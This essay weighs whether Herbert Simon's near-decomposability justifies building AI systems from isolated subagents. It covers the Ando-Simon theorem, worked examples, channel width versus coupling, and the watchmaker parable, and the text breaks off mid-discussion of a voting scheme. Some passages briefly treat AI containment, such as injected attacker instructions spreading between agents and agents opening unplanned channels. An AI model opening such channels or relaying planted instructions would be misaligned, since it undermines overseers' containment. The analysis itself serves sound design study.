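# Simon's near-decomposability as a design principle for AI systems

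## Simon's idea and the case for building AI on it

A near-decomposable system is one whose parts interact strongly within groups and weakly, but not negligibly, between groups. Herbert Simon, an American social scientist who also co-wrote some of the first artificial-intelligence programs, made the idea famous. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) argued that complex systems of very different kinds share this structure, that systems with it arise faster than systems without it, and that people find them easier to understand. Some AI developers now cite the paper as support for building systems from many small components, each of which receives little information about the whole task and passes little to the others. The paper supports this design only under several additional assumptions that Simon did not make.

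### What Simon claimed

Simon defined a complex system, roughly, as a large number of parts that interact in a way that is not simple, so that someone who knows the parts and the laws of their interaction still cannot easily work out what the whole will do. His central term is hierarchy, which he used more broadly than most people do. A hierarchy in his sense consists of subsystems, each made up of further subsystems, down to a lowest level that the investigator treats as elementary. It does not need to have anyone in charge. Simon called the special case with bosses a formal hierarchy, as in a company where every unit has a boss who answers to a higher boss. He remarked that even there the formal hierarchy "exists only on paper", because real employees deal with many people outside the lines of authority.

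Simon takes his examples of hierarchy from many fields. Firms, governments and universities have parts within parts, and families form villages, which form tribes. Cells make up tissues, which make up organs. Particles make up atoms, which make up molecules. A book divides into chapters, sections, paragraphs, sentences and words. Simon also counts a diamond as a hierarchy, but a very flat one, with an indefinite number of carbon atoms at the level directly below the crystal.

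In biology and physics, an observer can usually find the subsystems by looking at where things are. For societies, Simon proposed charting who talks to whom and looking for clusters of dense contact. He added that position is not always a guide to structure, because nerve cells and telephone wires allow strong interaction over great distances. The same is true of software, where two programs on separate machines can still affect each other heavily.

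Near-decomposability is a claim about how strongly a system's parts interact. In a very thin gas, the molecules hardly affect one another, so a physicist can treat each as if it were alone. As the gas grows denser, the forces between molecules begin to matter, but they remain weak compared with the forces that hold each molecule together. Simon drew two consequences for systems of this intermediate kind, both based on a theorem about matrices. In the short run, each subsystem behaves approximately independently of the others. In the long run, each depends on the others only in an aggregate way, so most of their internal detail doesn't affect it. For example, a sales department has to know roughly how much the factory will ship this month, but it doesn't need the factory's shift schedule.

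Simon sought to explain why nearly decomposable systems are common in nature when "vanishingly few" of all imaginable systems are nearly decomposable. He argued that complex forms have a fair chance of reaching completion only if they build up through stable intermediate stages, so hierarchies are the ones that "have the time to evolve". In *Near decomposability and the speed of evolution*, Simon (2002) similarly argued that nearly decomposable multicelled organisms are ubiquitous because they gain fitness much faster under mutation and natural selection.

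Simon explains why a structure is common by considering which forms reach completion. He doesn't address which finished forms work best, so his explanation doesn't by itself justify using that structure. In his parable of two watchmakers, both make very fine watches, but one goes out of business because he so seldom finishes one. Simon's reason for building in stages therefore applies to designers who face frequent interruptions or a long search by trial and error, while others need a different reason.

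Simon wrote that his theories might be relevant to other fields, but that "application would be too strong a term". He also left open whether the world looks hierarchic partly because we fail to understand whatever is not hierarchic. He partly addressed the designer's problem by extending the evolutionary argument to human problem solving, where a partial result that marks real progress towards a proof plays the role of a stable stage. The essay *Simon on complexity* notes that much of the 1962 text also went into *The Sciences of the Artificial*, his book on artificial systems, which covers engineering designs as well as firms and minds. But the 1962 paper gives no rule for how large a component should be or how much information it should have.

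### Language models, agents and modules

The AI designs discussed here run on language models. A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers adjusted during training, and it produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Its context is the text available to it when it produces its next output, such as instructions, documents and its own earlier words. The model has no information beyond this context and what training stored in its numbers. Contexts have a maximum length, and builders also worry that a long one fills up with stale or irrelevant material. *When to Use Subagents* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier work mostly credits teams of agents with preventing this "context pollution" and "context rot".

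An agent is a language model that can act as well as write. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop", where LLM stands for large language model. The programmer Simon Willison recommends this definition. The model outputs a request for a search, a calculation or a change to a file. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the model's context, and the model continues from there. A subagent is a running copy of a language model that is given one piece of a larger task and has its own context.

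A module is a part of a system that someone intends to build, test or replace on its own, and its interface is the agreed form in which its output reaches another module. "Module" describes a designer's intention, while "near-decomposable" describes how strongly the parts actually affect one another, so a system can be designed as tidy modules without being near-decomposable. Writers on organisations sometimes define modularity more strictly. *Modularity, near-decomposability and interdependence* equates it with full decomposability, or almost no interdependence between modules. Simon's near-decomposability is looser, since it allows links that are weak but still matter.

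Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) describes a design of the kind Simon's paper seems to favour, and recommends it as the starting point for most uses. A lead agent plans the work, assigns the pieces to subagents and combines the results. When a programmer proposes a change to shared code, for example, the lead sends one subagent to look for security holes, another to check that the tests cover the change, a third to assess style and a fourth to judge whether the change fits the architecture. Each subagent works in its own context and returns only "distilled findings", which the lead combines into a single review.

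According to *Anthropic Context Engineering*, a set of notes on the company's guidance, a subagent may use tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary of 1,000 to 2,000. The files it opened and the dead ends it tried never enter the lead agent's context. The subagents also don't talk to one another. If the security check finds a flaw that affects the architecture, the lead has to recognise the connection and pass it on, and Anthropic warns that critical details often get lost after several such handoffs. It recommends the pattern for subtasks with "minimal interdependence".

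Some much larger teams do not restrict information in this way. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes one lead and 999 helpers that produced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. They started from a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 lemmas from an earlier formalization. Each agent ran on its own virtual machine with no internet access, but all of them shared a code repository and a database, where they claimed tasks, left notes and logged finished work. Early attempts at the previous formalization had failed because agents lost track of the project's state.

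### The argument in seven premises

*Artificial Organisations* (Waites, 2026) makes the most direct argument for applying Simon's idea to AI. It summarises Simon's 1962 paper, then likens a language model's limited context to bounded rationality, the condition of people who must make decisions with limited attention, memory and computing power. Human organisations cope with these limits by dividing problems up and sending each piece of information to the people who need it, and Waites argues that teams of agents should do the same. The argument relies on a single analogy, but it needs seven premises when stated in full.

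1. Weakly coupled parts behave almost independently for a time. Coupling is how much a change in one part changes the behaviour of another. Where it is low, a builder can study and test one part without following all the rest.
2. Stable intermediate results make large work feasible. A stable intermediate result is a finished piece of work that survives when later work is interrupted or fails, so a job with many of them loses little at each mishap.
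3. Parts can be improved separately. A builder can change one part and keep the change if it helps, without undoing what the other parts already do well. This is what makes a system evolvable.
4. The tasks given to AI divide along few links. There are places to cut the job where a good choice in one piece seldom depends on the choices made in another. In other words, task interdependence is low across the cuts.
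5. Few links confine faults. A mistake, or an instruction planted by an attacker, has few routes from one part to the rest, and the system keeps working. This is robustness.
6. Learned components really are weakly coupled. A programmer writes an ordinary module with its boundary in view, whereas training adjusts a whole network at once. The premise has to hold between separately running models, and also inside a single network if anyone wants to treat regions of it as modules.
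7. The boundaries stay where the designer put them. Agents that can write files and send messages do not open new channels between themselves, and later training does not join what the designer kept apart.

The conclusion is that people should build AI systems from modules or subagents that each see little and exchange little.

Simon argued for the first three premises. Near-independence follows from the matrix theorem, the watchmakers illustrate the value of stable intermediate results, and his 2002 paper argues that separable parts speed up improvement. The case for AI also needs the other four premises, three of which are conditions that Simon could mostly observe. He could examine existing firms, cells and molecules to see how strongly their parts interacted. Someone who designs a team of agents has to ensure that the task can be divided, that the components are separable, and that the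 separation lasts. Simon's remark about hierarchies that exist only on paper is a reason not to assume the last of these.

Confining faults is a benefit that the watchmaker story does not contain. An interruption in the story destroys the piece being assembled, but the damage never spreads from one finished subassembly to the next, the way a false statement can spread from one agent's report into another agent's context.

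How much each premise matters depends on the purpose. A company that splits a literature search among ten subagents may save time even if all ten tend to miss the same papers. The claim that a system is safe because no single component can do much harm depends on the components failing independently and on the boundaries between them holding under pressure.

### Supporters and doubters

Waites favours compartments because he expects individual agents to be unreliable and wants the structure around them to compensate. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) makes the more usual engineering case that a team of models, each concentrating on a narrow sub-problem, can outperform one generalist, work in parallel and check one another's results. *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (2026) describes a system built on similar reasoning. The system, Minitap, operates a smartphone through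 five agents and three conventional program components, so that no one model has to keep track of the plan, the state of the screen and past actions all at once. Eric Drexler, a long-standing advocate of modular AI, has proposed organising even very advanced AI as a collection of bounded services.

Some doubts concern Simon's picture itself. Paul Cilliers, introducing a reprint of *The architecture of complexity*, praised the paper warmly but found it "a little optimistic" to assume that connections which cut across the hierarchy matter less. He wrote that these connections are nonlinear and that their effects are hard to predict in general. He preferred to think of complex systems as decomposable and non-decomposable at the same time. *Simon on complexity* similarly argues that when small differences in a society's starting conditions can grow into large differences in outcome, it is doubtful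 that anyone can separate one connected subsystem's influence from another's.

Other doubts concern AI in particular, and most are qualified. An exception is the essayist Gwern Branwen's argument that competition will favour general agents over limited tools. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools, with well-defined inputs and outputs, but have trouble when they must deal with one another as long-lived peers with no clear hierarchy. Yuan and colleagues find that subagents tend to help when the parts of a task are only sparsely linked, and that a single agent often does better on tightly coupled work. They object to delegating by default, and argue that the builder has to look at the task before deciding whether to divide it.

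## What near-decomposability means, and how it differs from a narrow channel

The first of the seven premises, that weakly coupled parts behave almost independently for a time, comes from a theorem in Ando and Simon's *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems* (1961). The theorem defines "weakly coupled" exactly and describes what happens after that time. It concerns how strongly the parts of a system affect one another, whereas designers of agent teams mostly control how much information the parts exchange. A link that carries very little information can still have a very large effect.

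### The matrix and the theorem

To test a system for near-decomposability, an analyst lists its parts along both the rows and the columns of a table, called a matrix, and writes in each cell how strongly the part in that row acts on the part in that column. The order of the parts is arbitrary, so the analyst can put parts that interact strongly next to one another. If all the large numbers then fall inside square blocks along the main diagonal, and every number outside the blocks is at most some small number ε (epsilon), the matrix is nearly decomposable. If every number outside the blocks is zero, the system is fully decomposable and is really several separate systems.

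Ando and Simon showed that a nearly decomposable system behaves in the short run like a set of subsystems that have no effect on one another. In the long run, it behaves like a small aggregate system with one variable for each subsystem, such as its total or average. The theorem gave economists a justification for ignoring the weak links when they study one market while holding the rest of the economy fixed, as they often do.

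*Stochastic Data Clustering* (Meyer and Wessell, 2010) illustrates the theorem with three small countries. Companies trade heavily with others in their own country and only a little across borders. At first, trade inside each country settles into stable proportions. Then the countries' totals drift slowly towards a worldwide equilibrium, while the proportions inside each country stay nearly the same. Someone following the slow stage therefore needs only one number per country.

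*Proof of the Simon-Ando Theorem* (Hartfiel, 1996) describes the same sequence for a Markov chain, a random process that moves between states with fixed probabilities. After fairly few steps, its position still depends on which group of states it started in, but no longer on which state within that group. After many more steps, the starting group makes no difference either.

### Two rooms with two cubicles each

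Simon explained the result with a building. Its outside walls insulate perfectly, the walls between rooms insulate well, and the partitions between cubicles insulate badly. If the cubicles start at very different temperatures, those within each room will be at nearly the same temperature after several hours, but the rooms may still differ a lot. After several days, the temperature will be almost the same throughout the building.

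A smaller version is easy to calculate. Rooms A and B each have two cubicles of equal size. The exchange rate between the two cubicles of a room is 1 per hour. This means that if one is a degree warmer than the other, it cools at a rate of one degree per hour. Each cubicle also shares a wall with the matching cubicle in the other room, where the exchange rate is ε = 0.01. The matrix has large numbers only in the two blocks that represent the rooms:

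| | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A1** | – | 1 | 0.01 | 0 |
| **A2** | 1 | – | 0 | 0.01 |
| **B1** | 0.01 | 0 | – | 1 |
| **B2** | 0 | 0.01 | 1 | – |

Cubicle A1 starts at 30 degrees and the other three start at 10. To find out what happens next, one looks for patterns of temperature that keep their shape as they fade. These patterns are the eigenvectors of the system, and the eigenvalues give the rates at which they fade. There are four of them here:

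- All four cubicles are equally warm. This pattern never fades, so its rate is 0.
- Room A is warmer than room B. This fades at a rate of 2ε, or 0.02 per hour.
- A1 and B1 are warmer than A2 and B2. This fades at a rate of 2 per hour.
- A1 and B2 are warmer than A2 and B1. This fades at a rate of 2 + 2ε, or 2.02 per hour.

The average temperature is 15 degrees, and the starting temperatures contain five degrees of each of the three fading patterns. The temperature of A1 after *t* hours is therefore

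$$T_{A1}(t) = 15 + 5e^{-0.02t} + 5e^{-2t} + 5e^{-2.02t}$$

The formulas for the other cubicles are the same except that some of the plus signs become minus signs. They give these temperatures:

| Time | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 hour | 21.2 | 18.6 | 10.1 | 10.1 |
| 3 hours | 19.7 | 19.7 | 10.3 | 10.3 |
| 2 days | 16.9 | 16.9 | 13.1 | 13.1 |
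| 10 days | 15.0 | 15.0 | 15.0 | 15.0 |

The temperature difference between the cubicles of room A halves about every 21 minutes, while the difference between the rooms halves about every 35 hours. Someone who ignored room B would predict that both cubicles of room A settle at 20 degrees, and after three hours that prediction would be off by only 0.3 degrees. From then on, one thermometer per room is enough to track temperatures throughout the building.

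In this building, an equation using only the rooms' average temperatures can describe exactly how those averages change, because every cubicle has the same contact with the other room. If only A1 and B1 shared a wall, the heat flow between the rooms would depend on the temperatures of those two cubicles, and an equation using only the averages would be approximate.

The final temperature is 15 degrees everywhere for any ε above zero. A wall that insulates ten times better only makes the rooms take ten times as long to reach it. Room A would stay at 20 degrees and room B at 10 only if ε were exactly zero. Ignoring room B is therefore nearly right after three hours but wrong by five degrees in the end. Weak coupling delays the influence of one part on another without removing it, so running time matters when building AI systems. Treating two components as independent may be harmless if both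 finish within an hour, but a mistake if they work on the same project for weeks.

If ε is 0.5, the patterns fade at rates of 1, 2 and 3 per hour. After one hour the cubicles are at 17.8, 15.9, 13.6 and 12.7 degrees. Differences inside a room disappear only about twice as fast as differences between rooms, compared with a hundred times as fast when ε was 0.01. By the time the cubicles in a room reach the same temperature, the rooms have nearly evened out too, so there is no long stage in which each room has settled but the building has not.

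Simon expected a similar separation of time scales in organisations. He noted the general belief that executives plan further ahead the higher they are in the hierarchy. He also thought that interactions between executives at higher levels probably last longer and happen less often.

### How accurate the approximation is

A small ε doesn't guarantee a good approximation. Courtois (1975), in *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems*, showed that for random processes the accuracy depends on the maximum coupling between groups and on two properties of the groups. One is their conditioning, which is roughly how much the calculated results shift when the numbers in the matrix change slightly. The other is their indecomposability, which is how far each group is from splitting into smaller groups. Courtois also derived a procedure for computing estimates to order ε².

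A link between groups is weak only in comparison with the links inside them. Suppose someone replaces the partitions between the building's cubicles with much better insulation, so that the exchange rate inside a room falls from 1 to 0.02. The rate between rooms is still 0.01, but the building now behaves exactly like the one with ε = 0.5, only fifty times more slowly. Similarly, two teams of agents that seldom affect each other are not nearly decomposable if the agents within each team also seldom affect one another.

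Errors can also build up over time. Sonnentag's thesis *Finding the Smallest Possible Exact Aggregation of a Markov Chain* (2025) gives an upper bound on them by comparing two calculations. One advances the small, aggregated model by a step and then expands the result to full size. The other expands first and then advances the full model. If the results always match, the aggregation adds no error. Otherwise, each step adds at most an amount of error proportional to the mismatch. The actual error may be much smaller, but an aggregated model that is accurate for ten steps can be inaccurate after a thousand.

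There is no agreed value of ε below which a system counts as nearly decomposable. Meyer and Wessell measure the strength of the links between two groups as a share of all the links in the system. The building scores about 1% on this measure when ε is 0.01 and 33% when it is 0.5. They give no cut-off, but suggest comparing a score with those of other groupings or of familiar systems. Computing the exact score is impractical for all but very small systems, because it requires finding the best of all possible ways to divide the parts.

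Some natural systems have an obvious threshold, as in Simon's example of chemical bonds. Covalent bonds, which hold molecules together, typically have energies of 80 to 100 kilocalories per mole, while hydrogen bonds have about 10. Setting ε just below the strength of a covalent bond therefore divides the system into molecules. We have no reason to assume a gap of this size between the links inside a group of AI agents and the links that leave it.

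### Whether a team of agents meets the theorem's conditions

The theorem assumes the system is linear, that the numbers in the matrix stay fixed, and that the analyst knows which parts belong to which group. A team of language-model agents fails the first condition, usually fails the second, and only partly meets the third.

In a linear system, effects are proportional to causes, so doubling the temperature difference doubles the flow of heat. Language models aren't linear. Adding "not" to an instruction can reverse what an agent does, while rewriting a whole paragraph may change nothing. Engineers often deal with nonlinearity by studying small disturbances near a steady state, where many systems are approximately linear. But a team writing a program has no steady state to return to, and a change of wording can't be made arbitrarily small.

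Linearity is especially important for the claim that only aggregates matter in the long run. The physicist W. M. Elsasser had argued that the detailed structure of molecules in a living cell would eventually affect the cell at every level, so nobody could average it out. Simon replied that biologists could separate the details that control slow development from those that control fast metabolism. His reply is convincing for systems in which most internal differences fade, as they do between cubicles, but less so for systems that amplify small differences. For example, if a subagent includes one invented figure from its notes in a summary, that detail can send the whole project in the wrong direction.

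The numbers in the matrix also have to stay the same. Heat passing through a wall doesn't change the wall, but a message can change how its recipient treats later messages. An agent that finds a colleague's results unreliable may discount everything the colleague sends afterwards. In the thousand-agent proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, agents claimed tasks from a shared database, so who depended on whom changed as the work went on. A designer can avoid some of these changes by using a fixed pipeline, in which each agent always receives the same form from the same predecessor.

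Agent teams come closest to meeting the condition that the groups are known, because the builder knows which agents exist and can log every message and file. But the theorem needs groups based on how strongly the agents interact, and these may not match their assigned roles. Meyer and Wessell use the theory in reverse to find such groups in data. They let a system evolve from some starting point, watch which values move together, and infer the groups from that.

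Engineers could use a related test to find groups of agents. They would alter one agent's output, rerun the rest of the team, and record which agents behave differently and after how many exchanges. This measures coupling directly, even if the system isn't linear. Engineers would also need repeated runs without any alteration, because language models usually choose their words partly at random and so vary somewhat between runs. The test covers only the alterations that engineers try. In a linear system, the effect of a small change predicts the effect of a large one, but with language models, finding that one altered message is harmless reveals little about the effect of another.

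The theorem therefore doesn't prove that any team of agents is nearly independent in the short run. It suggests what to measure and implies that the result will depend on how long the team runs.

### Simon's reservations

Simon noted that the smaller the ε one requires, the fewer imaginable systems qualify as nearly decomposable. He thought that in nature, however, systems in which everything affects nearly everything else about equally are rare. His "empty world hypothesis", which generalises near-decomposability, is that most things are only weakly connected with most other things.

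Simon explained that strong links stay local because forming one often uses up the capacity to form others. An oxygen atom can form two bonds, and when two oxygen atoms join, they use those bonds on each other, so oxygen molecules hardly stick to one another. People face a similar limit, because a person can carry on only one conversation at a time and can't be friends with large numbers of people. Simon noted that broadcasts are an exception, since one speaker can address an audience of any size.

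Much of the communication in AI systems resembles a broadcast. A database can answer requests from thousands of agents, and a builder can give them all the same instruction. An agent's limited context length is the closest equivalent to the limit on chemical bonds, because reading one long report leaves less room for others. But this limits how much an agent can take in, and an agent with little room may still react very strongly to the few words it receives.

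Simon also found a large exception in his own best example, the economy. A table of the flows of goods between industries shows that it is nearly decomposable, except that household consumption is strongly linked to most of the other subsystems. He thought a slight change to the definition would deal with this. The exception matters more for agent teams, because many are designed with one part that is strongly linked to the rest, so the other parts are all two steps from each other. In the arrangement that Anthropic recommends as a starting point, the lead agent exchanges information with every subagent. Many teams also share a set of files. Similarly, the layers of a transformer, the kind of network that most language models use, all read from and write to one shared internal state.

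Parts that are far apart can also be strongly linked, as in Simon's examples of nerves and telephone wires. He concluded that the more a system relies on specialised means of communication, the less we can infer about its structure from where its parts are, and software relies entirely on such means.

Simon wondered whether the world only looks hierarchic because analysing a complex system that is not hierarchical might take more memory and calculation than people have. He thought his evolutionary argument was "at least half the truth", but perhaps not all of it. The way people record information could add to the bias. Simon observed that someone drawing a face usually starts with the outline, then adds the features, and then adds details to each feature. This arrangement has no place for a relation between a detail of one part and a detail of another, so such relations tend to get lost.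 A diagram of an agent team has the same weakness, because it shows the agents and the planned connections between them but omits the file that two of the agents happen to edit.

### Weak coupling and narrow channels

Channel width is how much information can pass between two modules. Suppose a reviewing agent can send only "approved" or "rejected" to an agent that releases software. The channel carries just one bit, but the agents are strongly coupled because that bit determines whether the second agent sends new code to every customer or does nothing.

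The opposite also happens. A subagent might send a log of 50,000 tokens to another agent that stores it and almost never uses it. All four combinations are possible:

| | Weak coupling | Strong coupling |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow channel** | A daily "still running" message that changes nothing | The word "approved", which triggers a release |
| **Wide channel** | A long log that the receiver rarely consults | A full draft that the receiver revises line by line |

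A narrow channel limits how many different effects a sender can choose between. In a given situation, a reviewer with two possible messages can bring about at most two outcomes, and one with *n* bits can bring about at most 2ⁿ. The channel doesn't limit how large those outcomes are. Simon's theorem is about the size of the effects, while the proposal that subagents should see little and exchange little is mainly about the amount of information. The theorem therefore supports the proposal only if the builder also shows that the information has little effect.

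The philosopher John Haugeland treated near-decomposability and a narrow channel as the same property. In *Mind embodied and embedded*, he used principles of systems analysis to argue that the mind is not a separate component merely connected to a body and a world. He defined an interface, in a passage Clark quotes in *Reinventing Ourselves*, as a point of contact where the interactions between components are "well-defined, reliable and relatively simple". On the usual view, the nerves are such an interface, carrying simple instructions from the mind to the fingers. Haugeland thought that the nerves carry far too much, with too little simple structure, to be an interface. In excerpts from his book *Having Thought*, he calls the interactions high-bandwidth and adds that this means "high-intensity, in Simon's terms". He concluded that mind and hand form a single unit, though he allowed that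 Simon might be right about the glands.

Adams and Maher, in *Cognitive Spread*, follow Haugeland in using "coupling" and "high-bandwidth interaction" interchangeably. In their example, members of a university department interact intensely when they meet to decide whom to hire, then send the dean's office a simplified report. Adams and Maher count the meeting as interaction within a component and the report as interaction between components. This reasonably describes how much information passes, but not how much effect it has, since a report consisting of one name may determine how the dean spends a salary for the next thirty years.

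Another of their examples, the governor on James Watt's steam engine, separates the two properties even more clearly. Its weights spin outwards as the engine speeds up, which moves a linkage and partly closes the throttle valve. Adams and Maher rightly call the weights and the valve tightly coupled, but the linkage passes on only one quantity, the position of the weights.

Clark accepts much of Haugeland's view of perception but denies that an interface has to be narrow. His example is a set of computers joined by extremely fast connections. So much data flows between them that they can work as a single resource, but they are still distinct machines because an operator can disconnect one and plug in another at a well-defined point. For Clark, an interface is a point where parts can be detached and replaced.

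This is a useful test of whether something is a module, but it doesn't measure coupling. A builder can easily replace the reviewing agent with a different model, since the new one only has to answer "approved" or "rejected", but the replacement may still change which code reaches customers. Another of Clark's examples, a baseball player running to catch a ball, shows strong influence through what may be a narrow channel. The player can catch the ball without calculating where it will land, by running so that its path looks straight against the background. One visible quantity can therefore guide every step.

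Grouping parts by how they interact can also produce groups that conflict with ordinary labels. In *Haugeland on Systems*, Kenneth Aizawa objects that anatomists speak of the muscular system even though most muscles have no interface with one another. Aizawa suggests that the muscles are united partly by having a common function and working in the same way. Marcin Miłkowski replies that two mobile phones also have a common function, but nobody would call them a system. The disagreement applies to agent teams too. Four reviewing subagents may appear on a diagram as a "review group", but they don't form a block in Simon's matrix, because each interacts only with the lead agent.

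### Information hiding

Software engineers have their own tradition of keeping modules apart, which also differs from near-decomposability. Its classic statement is Parnas's *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972), which proposed that each module hide one design decision from the other modules, so that programmers can change the decision without rewriting the rest of the program. Parnas called this information hiding.

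Parnas's example is a program that makes an index of lines of text. It takes each line and repeatedly moves the first word to the end, so that "cats chase mice" also yields "chase mice cats" and "mice cats chase". It then prints all the results in alphabetical order. The conventional design divides the program by steps, with separate modules to read, rotate, sort and print the lines. All these modules use the same tables in memory. In Parnas's alternative, only one module contains the details of how the lines are stored. The other modules call it to get what they need, such as a particular character of a particular word.

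If the programmers decide to stop keeping all the lines in memory, they have to change every module of the conventional design but only one module of the alternative. Parnas also expected separate groups to be able to start work earlier on the alternative, because they would have to agree only on simple requests, not complicated tables.

Parnas pointed out, however, that both designs could use the same data formats and algorithms, and that the assembled code could be identical. A matrix of how strongly the parts of the running program affect one another would then be the same for both. Information hiding determines which modules a programmer has to rewrite after a design change, whereas near-decomposability concerns how the parts interact while the system runs.

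Modules can hide their internals well and still interact heavily. In Parnas's alternative design, almost every action uses the module that stores the lines. An ordinary implementation would therefore switch between modules much more often than the conventional design does, which would add a lot of overhead. Parnas proposed having a tool insert the routines directly into the code, and he accepted that the boundaries between modules might then be unclear in the finished program.

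Subagents provide some information hiding. If a subagent searches a company's documents and returns a short answer, the builder can replace the subagent's search software without changing the lead agent. This supports the premise that people can improve parts separately. It doesn't show that the parts are nearly independent while they run, because the lead agent may base its whole plan on the answer.

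Information hiding is also harder to maintain when modules communicate in ordinary language. Parnas found that his own design had mistakenly specified the order of the rotated lines. Other modules didn't need this information, and specifying the order ruled out some simpler ways of building the program. In a written report, nearly everything is visible to the reader, including features the sender never meant as information. A lead agent might treat the first item in a list as the most important, and then make worse decisions when a new subagent lists its findings alphabetically.

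### Statistical independence

Parts can also be uncoupled without being statistically independent. Changing the temperature in one building has no effect on a separate building on the same street, but their temperatures are correlated because both are exposed to the same weather. Similarly, two copies of a language model that never communicate may make the same mistake because they had the same training, even though a matrix of the interactions between them would contain only zeros.

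Strongly coupled parts can also look unrelated. A good thermostat turns up the heating whenever the weather gets colder and so keeps the room at 20 degrees. Records of the heating and the room temperature will show almost no correlation, because the heating varies all winter while the temperature stays the same. Switching the heating off would quickly show how much the room depends on it. An engineer can be misled in both ways by logs of agents at work, so to find out how strongly two agents are coupled, the engineer has to change what one of them does and watch the other.

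## Stable intermediate results: the watchmaker argument

The second premise is that stable intermediate results make large tasks feasible. Simon argued for it with a parable and some arithmetic, neither of which depends on the matrix theorem.

Hora and Tempus both make watches of about 1,000 parts, and customers keep phoning them. Tempus builds each watch in one go. Whenever he puts down an unfinished watch to answer the phone, it falls to pieces and he has to start again. Hora first builds subassemblies of ten parts, then joins ten of these into a larger subassembly, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch. When he answers the phone, he loses only his work on the current subassembly, so he prospers while Tempus loses his shop.

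### How much time the subassemblies save

Suppose that each time a watchmaker adds a part, there is a probability *p* that the phone interrupts him. Let *E*ₙ be the average number of additions he makes before he completes an unbroken run of *n*. He first has to complete a run of *n* − 1, and then he tries one more addition. With probability *p* the phone rings and he starts again from nothing. Therefore

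$$E_n = E_{n-1} + 1 + pE_n$$

Since a run of zero parts takes no additions, the solution is

$$E_n = \frac{(1-p)^{-n} - 1}{p}$$

With *p* = 0.01, Tempus needs about 2.3 million additions to finish a watch. Hora needs 10.6 for each run of ten, and a watch takes 111 such runs: 100 for the small subassemblies, ten for the larger ones and one for the watch itself. His total is about 1,170, so Tempus takes nearly 2,000 times as long.

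Simon estimated that Tempus would take 4,000 times as long as Hora to finish a watch. He reasoned that Hora has 111 times as many assemblies to complete, but Tempus loses 20 times as much work at each interruption (100 parts against five) and needs about 20,000 times as many attempts per completed assembly. The figure of five parts leaves out the work in successful attempts. Hora succeeds nine times out of ten, so his average attempt takes about 9.6 additions, and using that figure instead of five roughly halves the estimate.

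The advantage depends heavily on how often the phone rings:

| Chance of a call per addition | Additions by Tempus | Additions by Hora | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2,316,000 | 1,174 | 1,970 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,720 | 1,116 | 1.5 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,052 | 1,111 | 0.95 |

When calls are very rare, Tempus is faster, because Hora makes 110 extra joins to put his subassemblies together. They are equally fast at about one call in 5,000 additions. Dividing a job into stages therefore saves time only if failures are common enough, relative to the length of the job, that redoing the lost work would take longer than joining the pieces.

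Simon warned against taking his number seriously as an estimate for biology, though he thought his assumptions understated the advantage of building in stages. He also suggested that if each level combines about the same number of pieces, the time to build a complex form grows with the number of levels, which is far smaller than the number of parts. This growth rate requires many subassemblies to form at once, as molecules do. Hora has to build all 111 assemblies himself, but a team of agents can work in parallel.

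### The safe with clicking dials

Simon's second example is a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. A burglar who tries combinations blindly will on average try half of the 100¹⁰ possibilities, or fifty billion billion. If the safe is defective and each dial clicks when it reaches its correct setting, the burglar can set the dials one at a time, with about 50 tries for each, or 500 in all.

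Both examples assume there is some sign that a finished piece is sound. The burglar hears a click when a dial reaches the right setting. Hora's subassembly holds together when he puts it down, and Simon takes for granted that Hora assembled it correctly.

This assumption is different from weak coupling. The dials in the safe without clicks are completely uncoupled, since turning one doesn't move any of the others, but the burglar still needs fifty billion billion tries.

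The method can also work when the parts are strongly coupled. For example, the correct setting of each dial on a lock might depend on the setting of the dial to its left, with each dial clicking when it is right for that neighbour. Changing the first dial would then change the correct settings of all the others. A burglar who works from left to right still needs only about 500 tries, because later changes don't disturb the dials that have already clicked. The method fails if the dependence is circular, so that setting the last dial makes the first one wrong again.

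### Errors that nobody notices

A watchmaker always knows when the phone has rung, but a language model may carry on after a mistake, which then becomes part of the finished piece. If nobody phoned but each addition had a one in a hundred chance of introducing a hidden fault, only 43 in every million of Tempus's watches would be free of faults. Hora would do worse, with 14 in a million, because he also has to join his subassemblies together.

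Subassemblies become useful again if Hora can test them. With a perfect test, he can throw away each faulty subassembly as soon as he finishes it, and he needs about 1,230 additions and 123 tests per sound watch. Tempus can test only complete watches, so he needs 23 million additions per sound watch. But if Hora's test misses one faulty subassembly in ten, only about three in ten of his watches will be sound.

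Saving an agent's work to a file protects it from interruptions, as Hora's method does, but doesn't protect later work from a mistake in the file. An agent's result is stable enough for the watchmaker argument to apply only if someone or something has also checked it.

### A million moves without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that divides work even more finely than Hora does. Its task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third. The player moves one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, language models working alone usually succeeded with up to five or six disks, but their success rate then fell to zero.

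The system, called MAKER, gives each move to a separate agent. The agent's context contains the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, but no earlier history. The agent returns its move and the resulting position, which the system passes to the next agent.

MAKER checks each move by voting. It draws answers from the same model until one answer is *k* votes ahead of every other. Suppose that each answer is right with probability *q*, independently of the others, and that all the wrong answers are identical, which is the worst case. The right answer then wins the vote with probability

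$$\frac{q^k}{q^k + (1-q)^k}$$

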